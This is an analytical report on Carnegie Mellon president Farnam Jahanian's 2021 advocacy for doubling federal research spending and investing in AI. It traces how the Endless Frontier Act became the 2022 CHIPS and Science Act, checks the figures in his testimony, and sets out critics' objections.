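# Farnam Jahanian's advocacy for federal science funding, from the Endless Frontier Act to the CHIPS and Science Act

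## How the Endless Frontier Act became the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, a United States law enacted in August 2022, subsidizes domestic semiconductor factories and sets higher budget targets for the federal agencies that fund scientific research. The science half began two years earlier as a separate bill, the Endless Frontier Act, whose sponsors wanted to add a very large technology division to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most fields of science and engineering. Several university presidents publicly argued for the legislation, including Farnam Jahanian of Carnegie Mellon University.

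Jahanian is a computer scientist who became known for his research on internet routing and network security. From 2011 to 2014 he headed NSF's computing directorate, which had a budget of more than $900 million. He then joined Carnegie Mellon as vice president for research and has been its president since March 2018. He has therefore both helped distribute federal research money and led the kind of institution that receives most of it.

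### NSF and the two steps of federal funding

NSF pays outside researchers, mostly through competitive grants, instead of running research programs with its own staff. According to *The National Science Foundation*, an overview for Congress by Harris (2021), about 80 percent of the agency's research and education money goes to colleges, universities and academic consortia. Outside experts review the more than 50,000 proposals NSF receives each year, and a little over a quarter of the competing proposals won funding in fiscal year 2020. In early 2021, seven directorates, most organized by academic discipline, managed this work. Congress gave NSF $8.49 billion for fiscal 2021. After inflation, the budget had barely changed between 2010 and 2019.

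Congress funds the agency in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits spending up to a stated level but provides no money. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, a federal budget report, describes it as "guidance to a future Congress". An appropriation is the law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year.

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $11.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022. Congress then appropriated $9.87 billion, according to *FY23 Budget Outcomes*, from the American Institute of Physics. NSF could spend only the appropriated amount, and Congress was not required to provide the other $2 billion.

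### A name from 1945

The Endless Frontier Act took its name from *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report to the president by the engineer Vannevar Bush, director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime research agency. "New products and new processes do not appear full-grown", Bush wrote. He argued that they rest on new principles, which come from research in the purest sciences, so a country that wants new products has to support that research long before anyone can say what it will be good for.

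In his written testimony to Congress, *Reimagining our Innovation Future*, Jahanian (2021) credited Bush's belief in science with leading "directly" to the founding of NSF. "Directly" slightly overstates the link, since Congress didn't pass the founding act until 1950, but Bush's report is usually given that role. The 2020 bill used the report's title for a somewhat different purpose. Its sponsors wanted NSF to help turn research into products, whereas Bush had argued for research without a product in view.

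### The Senate bill and its House rival

Senators Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act on May 21, 2020. Representatives Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced it in the House the next day. The sponsors presented it as a response to China's investments in technology and to the pandemic, which Schumer said had shown how fast the American lead was shrinking.

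The bill would have renamed NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation and given it a technology directorate with $100 billion over five years. The directorate would have received $2 billion in the first year, rising to $35 billion in each of the last two, according to *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (Ambrose, 2020). That $35 billion was more than four times NSF's entire annual budget at the time, $8.3 billion.

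It was to work on no more than ten "key technology areas". Artificial intelligence and machine learning headed the initial list, which also included quantum computing, robotics, biotechnology and advanced energy. The sponsors fixed minimum shares for the money:

- 35 percent for technology centers at universities
- 15 percent for scholarships, fellowships and traineeships
- 15 percent for NSF's existing science directorates
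- 10 percent for test beds and fabrication facilities
- 5 percent for moving inventions from laboratory to market

That left a fifth uncommitted. The directorate could also depart from how NSF usually chose projects. According to the Association of American Universities' *Summary* of the bill, it could use peer review, the procedures of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), both or neither. DARPA is the Pentagon agency whose program managers have wide freedom to pick projects and steer them toward a goal.

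The sponsors had foreseen concern that the new technology directorate would take money from the rest of NSF. They included a "hold harmless" clause, under which the directorate would get nothing in any year when the budget for the rest of the agency fell after inflation. The bill also proposed another $10 billion over five years for a Commerce Department program of regional technology hubs in places that were not yet leading centers of innovation.

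That Congress ended in January 2021 without passing the bill. In February Schumer, by then majority leader, announced that a new version would be the "centerpiece" of a wider package on competition with China, as Ambrose reported.

In March 2021, House Science Committee chair Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and other committee leaders from both parties introduced the NSF for the Future Act. It too proposed a new directorate, but a much smaller one focused on "societal challenges" such as climate change, and it raised NSF's budget more gradually. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, had a separate bill. *House Science Committee Takes Broad Look at Innovation Strategy* (Peterson, 2021) reports that it would have doubled research funding at several science agencies. By the spring of 2021, few of the people writing these bills disputed that NSF should grow, but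 they differed over how fast it should grow and what the new directorate was for.

Jahanian first appears in the public record on April 15, 2021, when he testified before the House committee. The senators reintroduced their bill on April 21, and he welcomed it that day in Carnegie Mellon University's *Statement on The Endless Frontier Act* (2021), calling it and the House bill promising paths. He backed both bills again in an op-ed in The Hill on April 22. No statement of his from 2020 has turned up, but Rafael Reif, then president of MIT, published *Is the 'endless frontier' at an end?* (2020) in support of the Senate bill within two weeks of its original introduction.

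Carnegie Mellon may have been active earlier behind the scenes. Maderer wrote in a university announcement, *President Jahanian to Provide Congressional Testimony About Future of American Innovation*, that the university had "been engaged in discussions on many of these measures", but did not name the measures or the changes it sought. Still, Jahanian's first known comment on the technology directorate came eleven months after it was proposed.

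### Two packages and one law

The version of the Endless Frontier Act reintroduced in April 2021 placed a "Directorate for Technology and Innovation" inside the National Science Foundation, which kept its name. The Senate soon combined the bill with legislation from several other committees in the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA). In late May, *A Dozen Reforms for Congress to Get Serious on China* (2021), a memo from the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, put the package at more than 1,400 pages and about $200 billion. The Senate passed USICA in June, after cutting the technology directorate's proposed funding from $100 billion to $29 billion.

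The House responded in early 2022 with its own package, the America COMPETES Act, and in May a committee of members from both chambers began to reconcile the two. According to *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk* (Ambrose and Thomas, 2022), the talks stalled in early July. Chipmakers were warning that without quick action they might build in countries that already had subsidies, and the Senate considered passing the semiconductor money alone. A group of senators then persuaded colleagues to attach the science provisions, which the negotiators had agreed on earlier in the summer.

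The research budget targets came close to failing, and passed because they were attached to a semiconductor bill that Congress felt it could not delay. The Senate passed the combined bill by 64 votes to 33 on July 27, 2022, the House passed it by 243 to 187 the next day, and President Biden signed it on August 9. Congress had written it into an earlier bill on the legislative branch's own budget, and the law still has that bill's official title.

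The two chambers merged their lists of priorities for NSF. The directorate, now called the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), had to work on up to ten key technology areas, as the Senate wanted, and on up to five "societal, national, and geostrategic challenges", which was closer to the House's plan. Its initial technology list was the Senate's, which included artificial intelligence, but its budget was close to what the House had first proposed. The law's NSF title also uses the House bill's name, "National Science Foundation for the Future", and "Endless Frontier" appears nowhere in the table of contents.

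### What Congress paid for and what it authorized

Nearly all the guaranteed spending was for semiconductors. Section 102 of *Public Law 117–167* (2022) appropriated $52.7 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2027. The Commerce Department got $50 billion, with $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research and development. The Defense Department got $2 billion, and the State Department got $500 million for secure telecommunications and supply chains abroad. The remaining $200 million went to NSF to train people for the microelectronics industry. Companies could also claim a 25 percent tax credit on investment in chip manufacturing, which the Senate Commerce Committee valued at $24 billion, according to Landers (2022).

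NSF's larger sums were authorizations. Section 10303 of the law lists them by year, and AGORA reproduces it online in *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, Title III* (2022). The table shows them in billions of dollars. Its last column covers scholarships and fellowships that the law describes in its chapter on the TIP directorate but counts under NSF's education budget.

| Fiscal year | NSF in all | of which TIP directorate | of which scholarships and fellowships |
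|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 1.50 | 0.35 |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 3.35 | 0.80 |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 3.55 | 0.90 |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 4.10 | 1.00 |
| Total | 81.00 | 16.30 | 4.00 |

Some accounts, including the American Educational Research Association's *CHIPS and Science Act, Reauthorizing NSF, Signed into Law*, list $20 billion for the directorate. The last column probably explains the difference, since $16.3 billion and $4 billion add up to about $20 billion.

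The Computing Research Association's *"Chips and Science" NSF Legislation, Formerly the USICA and COMPETES Acts* (2022) lists NSF's fiscal 2022 funding as $8.84 billion. The 2027 target was a little more than double that. Two thirds of the increase was to come in the first two years, so the plan depended heavily on the first two appropriations.

Congress also divided the increase very differently from the 2020 bill. Five more years at the 2022 level would have totaled about $44 billion, so Congress had authorized about $37 billion of growth. Less than half of that growth was for the technology directorate, whereas the 2020 bill had put its whole $100 billion there, though some of that money would have gone back to the science directorates.

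The act also set funding targets for other agencies. By 2027, the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, was to receive $10.8 billion a year, an increase of nearly half. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on measurement and technical standards, was to roughly double to $2.3 billion. The act kept the regional hubs and their $10 billion, though that money too was only authorized.

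The figure most often attached to the law, $280 billion, combines different kinds of support that Congress never voted on as a single sum. McKinsey's *The CHIPS and Science Act* breaks it down into about $200 billion for research and commercialization, $52.7 billion for semiconductors, $24 billion in tax credits and $3 billion for other technology programs, including wireless. The research figure is the least certain. The Biophysical Society's *CHIPS and Science Act Implementation* puts public research at $174 billion, while the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke counted about $102 billion for the main science agencies. NSF's $81 billion alone would make up most of that $102 billion, so Lewis-Burke was presumably not counting the agencies' full budgets.

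The official cost estimate is a better guide to what the law committed the government to spend. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $79.3 billion over ten years, including $3.1 billion for research and innovation, according to *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. By this estimate, roughly $200 billion of the well-known $280 billion, including nearly all the money for NSF, still depended on later votes.

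Scientific societies knew that Congress might not fund the increases it authorized. It had authorized steep growth for NSF and the same two partner agencies in 2007 and again in 2010, and appropriations had fallen well short both times. A group of science organizations therefore asked for a guaranteed "down payment" of $10 billion in the final bill, but Congress left it out.

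## Jahanian's case for doubling research spending and investing in AI

Jahanian asked for much more money than either of the bills he endorsed would have authorized. Those bills were mostly about NSF, but he wanted Congress to double research spending across the whole federal government "over the next several years" and to make targeted investments in AI and a few other technologies.

Jahanian made the case twice in April 2021. He submitted written testimony to the House Science Committee and spoke at its hearing alongside Norm Augustine, a former chief executive of the defense company Lockheed Martin; Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist; and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary. A week later, The Hill, a Washington newspaper, published a condensed version of his argument as an op-ed, *The U.S. must invest in research and innovation to broaden economic opportunity* (2021).

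### The argument in outline

Without its examples, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Federal research money has seeded whole industries, but the payoff is slow and unpredictable, so the funding has to start early and stay steady.
2. Discovery is speeding up, because data, computing and AI now drive advances in nearly every field at once.
3. Other countries, China above all, have copied the American system and are increasing their spending faster.
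4. The benefits reach too few people. A Brookings Institution study found that 90 percent of technology-related job growth had taken place in five coastal metropolitan areas.
5. So the United States should double federal research spending, train and attract more scientists, build better research infrastructure, and help more regions turn research into companies and jobs.

Jahanian called the last of these proposals expanding the "geography of U.S. innovation". He wrote that the economic divide, "as much as increased international competition", should define a new Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that set off an earlier surge in American science spending. He also accepted that new technology had helped to cause the divide. The regional proposal is therefore an important part of his case, because extra research money that followed the existing pattern could easily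 widen the divide.

Faster discovery and foreign competition are reasons to spend more, but it is less clear why spending should double. The same reasons would support a 50 percent increase just as well, and Jahanian offered no calculation to justify doubling. Doubling is a familiar goal in Washington. At the hearing, Representative Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, recalled that Congress had once doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and remarked that "this is not a new term".

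### Checking the figures

Jahanian wrote that the United States accounted for 69 percent of the world's spending on research and development (R&D) in 1960 and only 29 percent in 2020. Both figures include spending by companies as well as governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Research and Development Expenditures* (2022) reports a similar fall, from 69 to 31 percent. American spending grew strongly over those sixty years, but the country's share fell because spending elsewhere grew faster. With a small fraction of the world's people, the United States could hold a 69 percent share only while most other countries did very little research.

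Jahanian overstated how far federal R&D spending had fallen. He wrote that it had dropped from more than 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) at the end of the 1960s to slightly less than 0.7 percent. According to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, it peaked at 1.86 percent in 1964 and was 1.5 percent in 1969. Measured from the 1969 figure, federal R&D still fell by more than half relative to the economy. Augustine gave the 1.5 percent figure at the same hearing, and nobody asked about the difference. The next day the university repeated Jahanian's higher number in its summary, Maderer's *Three Key Takeaways from President Jahanian's Congressional Testimony* (2021).

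Later in his testimony, Jahanian noted that federal spending on research alone, basic and applied, had hovered around 0.4 percent of GDP for about half a century. If so, the decline in federal R&D over that period was almost entirely in development, which turns knowledge into new products and, for the federal government, largely means military systems. Doubling research spending would therefore have taken it to a level that, on his own figures, the government had not reached in fifty years, rather than restoring one lost since 1970. Doubling may still be a good idea, but the much-quoted fall in federal R&D is weak evidence for it.

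He also said that total American R&D, public and private, had stagnated at 2.4 to 2.7 percent of GDP for nearly half a century. The claim comes from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Perils of Complacency*, and it was out of date, though Jahanian may not have had the latest numbers. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts the total at about 2.1 percent in the late 1970s, over 3 percent in 2019 and 3.36 percent in 2020. Companies accounted for nearly all of the recent increase. Their R&D rose from 1.7 percent of GDP in 2012 to 2.4 percent in 2020, while the federal share fell.

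On this measure, known as research intensity, Jahanian ranked the United States tenth in the world in his testimony and ninth in his op-ed, which used a newer international comparison. The country was still first in total spending, according to a summary of the testimony's source by SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes regional innovation. China may not have been among the countries ahead in research intensity. In 2015 it spent 2.1 percent of its GDP on R&D, compared with 2.7 percent in the United States, according to Eos (2018), a science magazine.

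### The comparison with China

Jahanian wrote that R&D investment had "soared by an average of 18 percent annually in China" in recent years, while "U.S. federal spending rose by just over 4 percent each year". In a footnote, he cites the National Science Board's two-page summary *The Rise of China in Science and Engineering* (2018).

Both figures from the Board, which governs NSF, cover total domestic R&D from 2000 to 2015, regardless of who paid for it. By adding the word "federal", Jahanian compared all of China's R&D spending with only the federal part of U.S. spending. The period he called "recent years" had also ended more than five years earlier.

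The slip hardly changes the number. Federal R&D spending grew by about 3.8 percent a year over that period and total R&D spending by about 4.2 percent, before adjusting for inflation, based on the yearly figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' table of GDP and R&D spending since 1953. China's spending grew several times faster than either, although it started from a very low level, about 5 percent of world R&D in 2000.

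The National Science Board page's figures on basic research matter more for his case. In 2015, China spent 5 percent of its R&D money on basic research and the United States spent 17 percent, which works out to about $20 billion and $84 billion. Jahanian listed basic research funding among the measures on which China was "rapidly closing in". That may have been true, but China was still far behind. Its big push was in development, and Jahanian was not asking Congress to double development spending.

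He also wrote that more students earn bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in China than in the European Union, Japan and the United States combined. That looks slightly too strong. By the Board's rounded figures for 2014, China had 22 percent of the world's total, the same share as the European Union and the United States combined, without Japan.

### What a doubling would have cost

American GDP was about $23.6 trillion in 2021, so 0.4 percent of it was about $94 billion. Doubling research spending from that level would have cost another $94 billion a year. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency* puts the figure slightly lower, at $86.2 billion committed to basic and applied research in fiscal 2021.

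| Agency | Basic and applied research, fiscal 2021 ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 40.5 |
| Department of Energy | 10.8 |
| Department of Defense | 9.7 |
| NASA | 7.1 |
| National Science Foundation | 6.7 |
| All others | 11.4 |
| Total | 86.2 |

Doubling research spending would have added roughly $86 billion to $94 billion a year once complete. If Congress had phased in the lower amount in equal steps over five years, the extra spending would have totaled about $260 billion, more than twice the $100 billion in the original Endless Frontier Act. *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (Sargent, 2022) reports that President Biden requested $10.7 billion more for basic and applied research in his fiscal 2022 budget. That was about an eighth of the increase Jahanian was asking for.

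The table also shows that doubling NSF's research spending alone would have covered only about 8 percent of the increase. If every agency had kept its share, nearly half of the new money would have gone to the National Institutes of Health. Jahanian presumably had a different division in mind, given his list of technologies, but he didn't propose one. He also didn't say whether he meant doubling the dollars or doubling the share of GDP. Doubling the share would cost more in a growing economy.

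Doubling federal research spending would also have done little to raise the American share of world R&D, which Jahanian used to show how far the country had slipped. An extra $86 billion in 2020, with other countries' spending unchanged, would have raised that share from about 31 percent to 33 percent. The better argument for the money is what the research would produce, and he supported that argument mainly with a single example.

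### Self-driving vehicles as the worked example

Jahanian wrote that many people date the history of self-driving vehicles from March 13, 2004, when fifteen vehicles set out to drive themselves along a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had organized the race in the hope that such vehicles could one day replace people in dangerous military operations. None of the vehicles finished, but the contest and its successors drew engineers, programmers and students to work on self-driving technology.

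Jahanian argued that these teams built on earlier research. Between 1980 and 2003, university research centers had worked on parts of the problem: how a machine moves, detects and avoids obstacles, interprets images, and measures distance with radar or lasers. He counted eight federal agencies that had funded curiosity-driven work in these areas, including NSF, NASA and the Departments of Energy, Transportation and Defense. The researchers relied on computer science departments and university computing centers that NSF and DARPA had supported since the 1960s.

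Companies came last, and by 2021, Jahanian wrote, Pittsburgh had more than 80 in robotics, with over 3,000 employees. Many had grown directly out of Carnegie Mellon. Self-driving vehicle firms had attracted billions of dollars for engineering centers there. He also cited a consultancy's forecast, prepared for the chipmaker Intel, that self-driving technology could add $2 trillion to the American economy by 2050.

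The example supports his first premise well, because twenty-odd years of research came before the race and no company would have waited that long for a return. It is much weaker evidence for doubling, because Jahanian chose a success from his own campus. To know what another $86 billion a year would buy, Congress would also have needed to hear about research that led nowhere and good proposals that agencies had turned down for lack of money. Moniz touched on the second point when he told the committee that some competitions had so many good proposals for so little money that the selection was almost random.

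Pittsburgh was also Jahanian's model for other regions. Representative Dan Kildee, a Michigan Democrat from Flint, where carmaking had declined, asked what older industrial cities could learn from it. Jahanian credited Pittsburgh's recovery to its investment in education and research and to close ties between public institutions and companies. He recommended "innovation hubs" around universities, along with nearby organizations that help new companies get started. "It's not a self-serving comment", he said of the role he saw for universities, though it favored institutions like his own. Flint has no university comparable to Carnegie Mellon. His written testimony partly addresses this problem, noting that more than 200 institutions around the country, in rural areas as well as cities, each spend at least $50 million a year on R&D and could anchor similar hubs.

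### What he wanted for AI

Jahanian made a similar historical argument about AI as a whole. Representative Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who co-chaired the Artificial Intelligence Caucus, asked him which metrics Congress should use to judge how the United States was doing against China. Before answering, Jahanian said people think AI "just came to fruition overnight", but the country was leading because it had paid for foundational research, meaning research without a product in view, for 40 to 50 years. He said advances in machine learning and deep learning had resulted from these investments by NSF, DARPA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

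His answer on metrics was less detailed. He suggested measuring whether the country was producing enough skilled people to keep pace with innovation and how far AI was progressing in areas such as healthcare, manufacturing, transportation and energy. His third suggestion, to watch what other countries were doing and "out-innovate" them, restates the goal. He did not mention the performance of AI systems themselves or the computing power available to each country. He also gave no numbers or thresholds for any of his suggestions, so his answer did not show members of Congress how to tell whether the United States was ahead.

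His testimony and op-ed are more specific about what the government should do. Both list technologies that need targeted investment, starting with AI and followed, in slightly varying order, by robotics, advanced manufacturing, materials, biotechnology, quantum computing and next-generation wireless. He picked these because so many other fields depend on them. One of his examples was an NSF-funded team that combined AI with high-performance computing to simulate the coronavirus's spike protein, the part that attaches to human cells, in a model of 305 million atoms. He wanted this money to come on top of support for all other fields, and to pay for both foundational research and use-inspired research, which seeks understanding but starts from a practical need. He did not propose a dollar amount for AI.

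Jahanian also called for large cloud computing resources for research, sensor networks, and test sites where researchers could try out systems at full scale. He proposed a "National Data Initiative" to help scientists collect, organize, store and share far more data, and faster broadband to connect these resources. These proposals are the most concrete part of his AI program. Training modern AI systems takes large amounts of data and expensive computers, and a university group without access to either can't do much of the research he wanted to fund.

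Jahanian used commercial forecasts to show what was at stake. According to the testimony, the world market for AI would reach nearly $1.4 trillion by 2030. The op-ed cites the research firm Gartner's prediction that 75 percent of enterprises would move from trying out AI to running it in their operations by the end of 2024. The prospect of such profits also gave companies a reason to pay for AI themselves, so the case for federal funding depends on the claim that they won't pay for the early stages. Augustine made that claim more bluntly than Jahanian did, telling the committee that industry "will invest heavily in development, but not in R". He recalled that when his own company announced plans to spend more on research, its shares fell 11 percent in four days.

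Jahanian said very little about AI's risks. In his written testimony, he acknowledged that AI has "ethical, policy and privacy implications that humanity must consider", in a sentence that went on to describe its benefits. Later in the testimony he recommended that the country "embed a focus on ethics, privacy and workforce impacts" in science education and research at all levels. He said more about jobs. He expected some industries to shrink as machines overtook human abilities, and cited an estimate that up to 11 million workers would need new skills within three years. He proposed training throughout people's working lives, especially in skills such as communication and critical thinking.

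Neither the testimony nor the op-ed contains any argument about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. The op-ed doesn't mention the ethics of AI. No committee member asked about these subjects. Jahanian named cyberattacks as the biggest threat to the country's prosperity and security.

### Competing with China while keeping research open

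Jahanian wanted the United States to respond to China by spending more on research and staying open. He called theft of intellectual property, espionage and cyberattacks by foreign states direct threats to national security, and wrote that the country must act against them. But he warned that it must not "retreat from global engagement" or change how it conducts research.

Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, pressed the witnesses on this. He said that China spends its money on development, which implies that it builds on basic research from the United States and elsewhere, and asked how universities could make sure that Chinese students did not undermine the open system. Jahanian replied that the threat went well beyond universities. He said universities were training staff, reviewing foreign gifts, contracts and collaborations, enforcing rules on conflicts of interest, and protecting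 researchers who travel abroad. He didn't say which fields, if any, should be less open. Arnold, who favored openness in her own field, accepted that some research might need more protection but left it to others to say which.

Babin had identified a real difficulty, because Chinese companies can also use open American research, and doubling the research budget doubles what they can use. Moniz replied most directly, saying that the United States should keep the system open but move faster from basic research to finished products, so that openness works to the country's advantage. Jahanian's proposals for moving discoveries from the laboratory into companies serve the same purpose, although he presented them mostly as a way to spread jobs.

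A country can also benefit from open research by keeping the people who do it. Jahanian, who came to the United States at 16, wanted to double the number of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering, and he expected many of them to come from abroad. He wrote that about a third of those who earned doctorates in science and engineering at American universities were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and that 80 percent of international students in critical fields wanted to stay.

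In his written testimony, Jahanian asked only for help in "facilitating the ability of foreign students who earn advanced degrees to remain". In person he went further. When Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what he would tell foreign students trying to find their way through the immigration system, he said the responsibility lay more with the country than with the students. He told her he would "go out on a limb" and "stamp a green card on these students' diplomas" in fields of critical need.

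## Objections to the plan and the answers to them

No member of the Senate Commerce Committee voiced doubts about the size of the Endless Frontier Act's $100 billion investment at the committee's May meeting, according to *Landmark Legislation Advances in the Senate Commerce Committee with Strong Bipartisan Agreement* (2021), an account by the law firm Covington. The senators argued mainly about who should receive the money. Other critics, including two of Jahanian's fellow witnesses at the House hearing, had more basic doubts about the plan.

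### A technology mission for NSF

Ernest Moniz, the former energy secretary, wanted NSF to do more. He told the House hearing that it could lead a government-wide program on "platform technologies" such as AI and synthetic biology, and could fund more fundamental research chosen with a use in mind. But he objected to adding "a major focus on technology development and commercialization", which he said would be "a major risk to the nature and culture of the agency" and later called a "slippery slope". Peterson took the warning as a reference to the Endless Frontier Act.

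Moniz was defending a division of labor. NSF covers all of science, while agencies such as the Energy Department have narrower missions and can take research closer to use. Small-business grants help companies with the next stage. If NSF began to favor work with a product in sight, no other agency would have a broad duty to fund everything else. *Why the Federal Government Must Put More Money Toward Basic Science*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, raises a similar concern, arguing that what the government funds matters as well as how much it spends. According to *Senators Pump Brakes on Endless Frontier Act* (Ambrose, 2021), some senators also had doubts about transforming NSF, and the sponsors delayed reintroducing the bill because of the pushback.

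Frances Arnold, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was more concerned with who chooses the research. She called herself "a bottoms-up person" and wanted at least three times as many portable fellowships, which students can take to the university and project they prefer. She didn't think the government should dictate their research area, which listing ten technologies in a bill does to some extent. But she also said that much creativity is wasted without structure. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, suggested picking fellows in priority fields such as AI and then trusting them to follow their interests, she called it "a great idea".

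Jahanian answered that Congress faced a "false choice" between curiosity-driven research and strategic work on emerging technologies. He said research runs along a continuum from foundational discovery to use-inspired work, and that the internet and mRNA vaccines came from support at every point along it. This is a fair description of how research happens, and Arnold said much the same about her own laboratory. But it only partly answers Moniz, who also believed in a continuum and was asking which agency should cover which part.

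The argument also doesn't settle how to design the directorate. In *How Congress Ruined the Endless Frontier Act*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center think tank in Washington, Hammond (2021) likewise called applied versus basic science a "false dichotomy". He concluded that the directorate should have more independence and a stronger applied focus, which is close to what Moniz feared.

Jahanian avoided the choice by calling for more money, so that the targeted investments would come on top of support for every other field. That works while total funding is growing. If Congress provides less than planned, someone has to decide which part of the continuum will be underfunded.

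In *Investing in Technology and Innovation is an Economic and National Security Priority*, Khanna and Schumer explained that, as a safeguard, the renamed foundation in their 2020 bill would have two deputy directors, one of them responsible for NSF's existing operations. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the House committee's chair, disliked that kind of separation. She wanted the new directorate to work as a partner of the others, and feared that policymakers would neglect fundamental research for a "shiny new object".

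Jahanian's own position on structure is less clear. In his written testimony, he said the moment "demands the creation of a new directorate" and asked Congress to give NSF flexibility in structuring it. At the hearing, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether larger budgets or structural change should come first. Jahanian said that both mattered, but that "forcing down certain structures on agencies has a significant risk". He did not name a bill, and within a week he had endorsed both bills.

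The House bill fit that warning better. By Johnson's account, it strongly encouraged NSF to experiment with different ways of choosing projects and allowed the director to try the DARPA model without requiring it. The Senate bill decided more in advance. It put the $100 billion into the new directorate and included no overall authorization for the rest of NSF. Endorsing both bills makes sense if Jahanian saw them as drafts for Congress to merge, and his description of the Senate bill as a "promising pathway" suggests that he did. But he never said publicly which of the Senate bill's structures he considered risky, so his warning gave Congress little to act on. He and Moniz also differed on commercialization more than their shared caution suggests, because Jahanian wanted the directorate to support work all the way to "prototyping and deployment".

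### Competition with China as the purpose

Johnson accepted that China's rise created real challenges, but she didn't want American science to be defined by it. She said in her opening statement, "We will lead by being our own best selves, not by emulating China." She developed the point in *A Bipartisan Vision for the Future of American Science* (2021), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* that appeared six days after the Senate bill.

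Johnson starts from an observation by Andrew Schrank of Brown University that a competitive country isn't necessarily a fair, sustainable or secure one. China's industrial policy, he wrote, had improved neither equity nor sustainability. Johnson concluded that the new directorate should work directly on problems such as health, inequality and climate change. She argued that solving them would produce new technologies and industries, so the country would gain its competitive advantage anyway. She added that competition with China "is not inspirational to students and scholars" who want to solve problems where they live.

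She also objected to copying DARPA on practical grounds. She wrote that the agency's model strongly favors the top 30 or so research institutions and measures progress by milestones, which suit developing a new device better than solving a problem with social causes.

Johnson's argument is weak where it moves from solving problems to gaining competitive advantage. She criticized the assumption that basic research automatically gets used, but her own route to new industries also requires some faith. Her historical example is Research Applied to National Needs, a short-lived NSF program of the 1970s that led to the government's small-business research grants and NSF's engineering research centers. The example shows that problem-driven programs can leave useful institutions behind, but it is weaker evidence that they make a country more competitive.

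Jahanian agreed with much of this. One of his three reasons for acting was the widening gap in economic opportunity, which he listed separately from foreign competition. He wrote that the success of regional innovation should not be measured "merely by commercial terms and metrics", and mentioned better prenatal care and less food insecurity as possible goals. But he also wrote that the country would "win by out-investing and out-innovating", and his list of technologies closely resembled the Senate's.

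Johnson, too, thought the country could pursue both aims. But the aims can conflict when an agency has to choose between proposals. A program meant to outpace China would send money to the strongest laboratories, while one meant to reduce inequality would send more to places that have few such laboratories. Jahanian's proposal to build hubs around 200 research institutions falls between the two, and he didn't say which aim should take priority.

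Hammond objected, by contrast, that Congress was paying too little attention to how China competes. He cited the analyst Emily de La Bruyère, who argued that China spends little on basic science because it expects to get the important discoveries from elsewhere, and concentrates on applying them at scale. If so, more American basic research could also help China. The economist Robert Atkinson was still making a related case in 2026, when he called for "bold reforms in the U.S. research system" in response to China's progress in *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*. Atkinson also co-wrote the Brookings study from which Jahanian took his figure on job growth in five coastal areas, so concern about China and concern about neglected regions can go together.

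### Waste, and money that might not last

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed the spending altogether. In *Wasteful Endless Frontiers Act Won't Counter China's Rising Influence*, he doubted that Apple or Google would exist if Congress had been in charge of technology investment 40 years earlier. He argued that because government has no profit motive, political considerations replace sound investment decisions, and companies answer to Congress instead of investors. He added that the country would be borrowing from China to pay for a program against China. He took the argument to the Senate floor on May 28, 2021, and warned of the $28 trillion national debt, Fox News reported.

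Most of Paul's op-ed is a list of grants he found ridiculous, including $585,000 for a study of online dating and nearly $700,000 for putting shrimp on a treadmill. The eight projects he priced add up to about $4.3 million, and the oldest dates from 1975. NSF's budget for 2021 alone was about 2,000 times that total. The list therefore can't show how much of NSF's money goes to waste, though his point about incentives doesn't depend on it.

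Jason Owen-Smith, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, replied in The Hill, and the Ford School of Public Policy's *Invest in innovation* (2021) reprints much of his reply. He shared some of Paul's dislike of congressional micromanagement, but pointed out that NSF and the scientific community choose the grants. He also used Google as an example. In 1970 NSF spent $500,000 on indexing citations in physical science journals, and in 1974 it gave $81,000 to a sociologist's project on networks of company directors. Both sound like candidates for Paul's list, but the patent for PageRank, the search algorithm on which Google's founders built the company, cites discoveries from both.

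The example shows that a grant's title is a poor guide to its value. It doesn't show how often such grants lead to useful results, and Owen-Smith wrote that people should judge the whole portfolio. But his evidence on the portfolio is weaker. He reported that former NSF trainees find jobs in all 50 states and that NSF projects buy supplies in all 435 congressional districts. One could make a similar claim about the purchases of almost any large federal program.

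The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *The Endless Frontier Act Is Deeply Flawed* to the bill's new offices, centers and hubs because they would use up "money that could be spent on science proper". That criticism would count against Jahanian's proposals for new institutions near universities, but much less against his request for more research grants.

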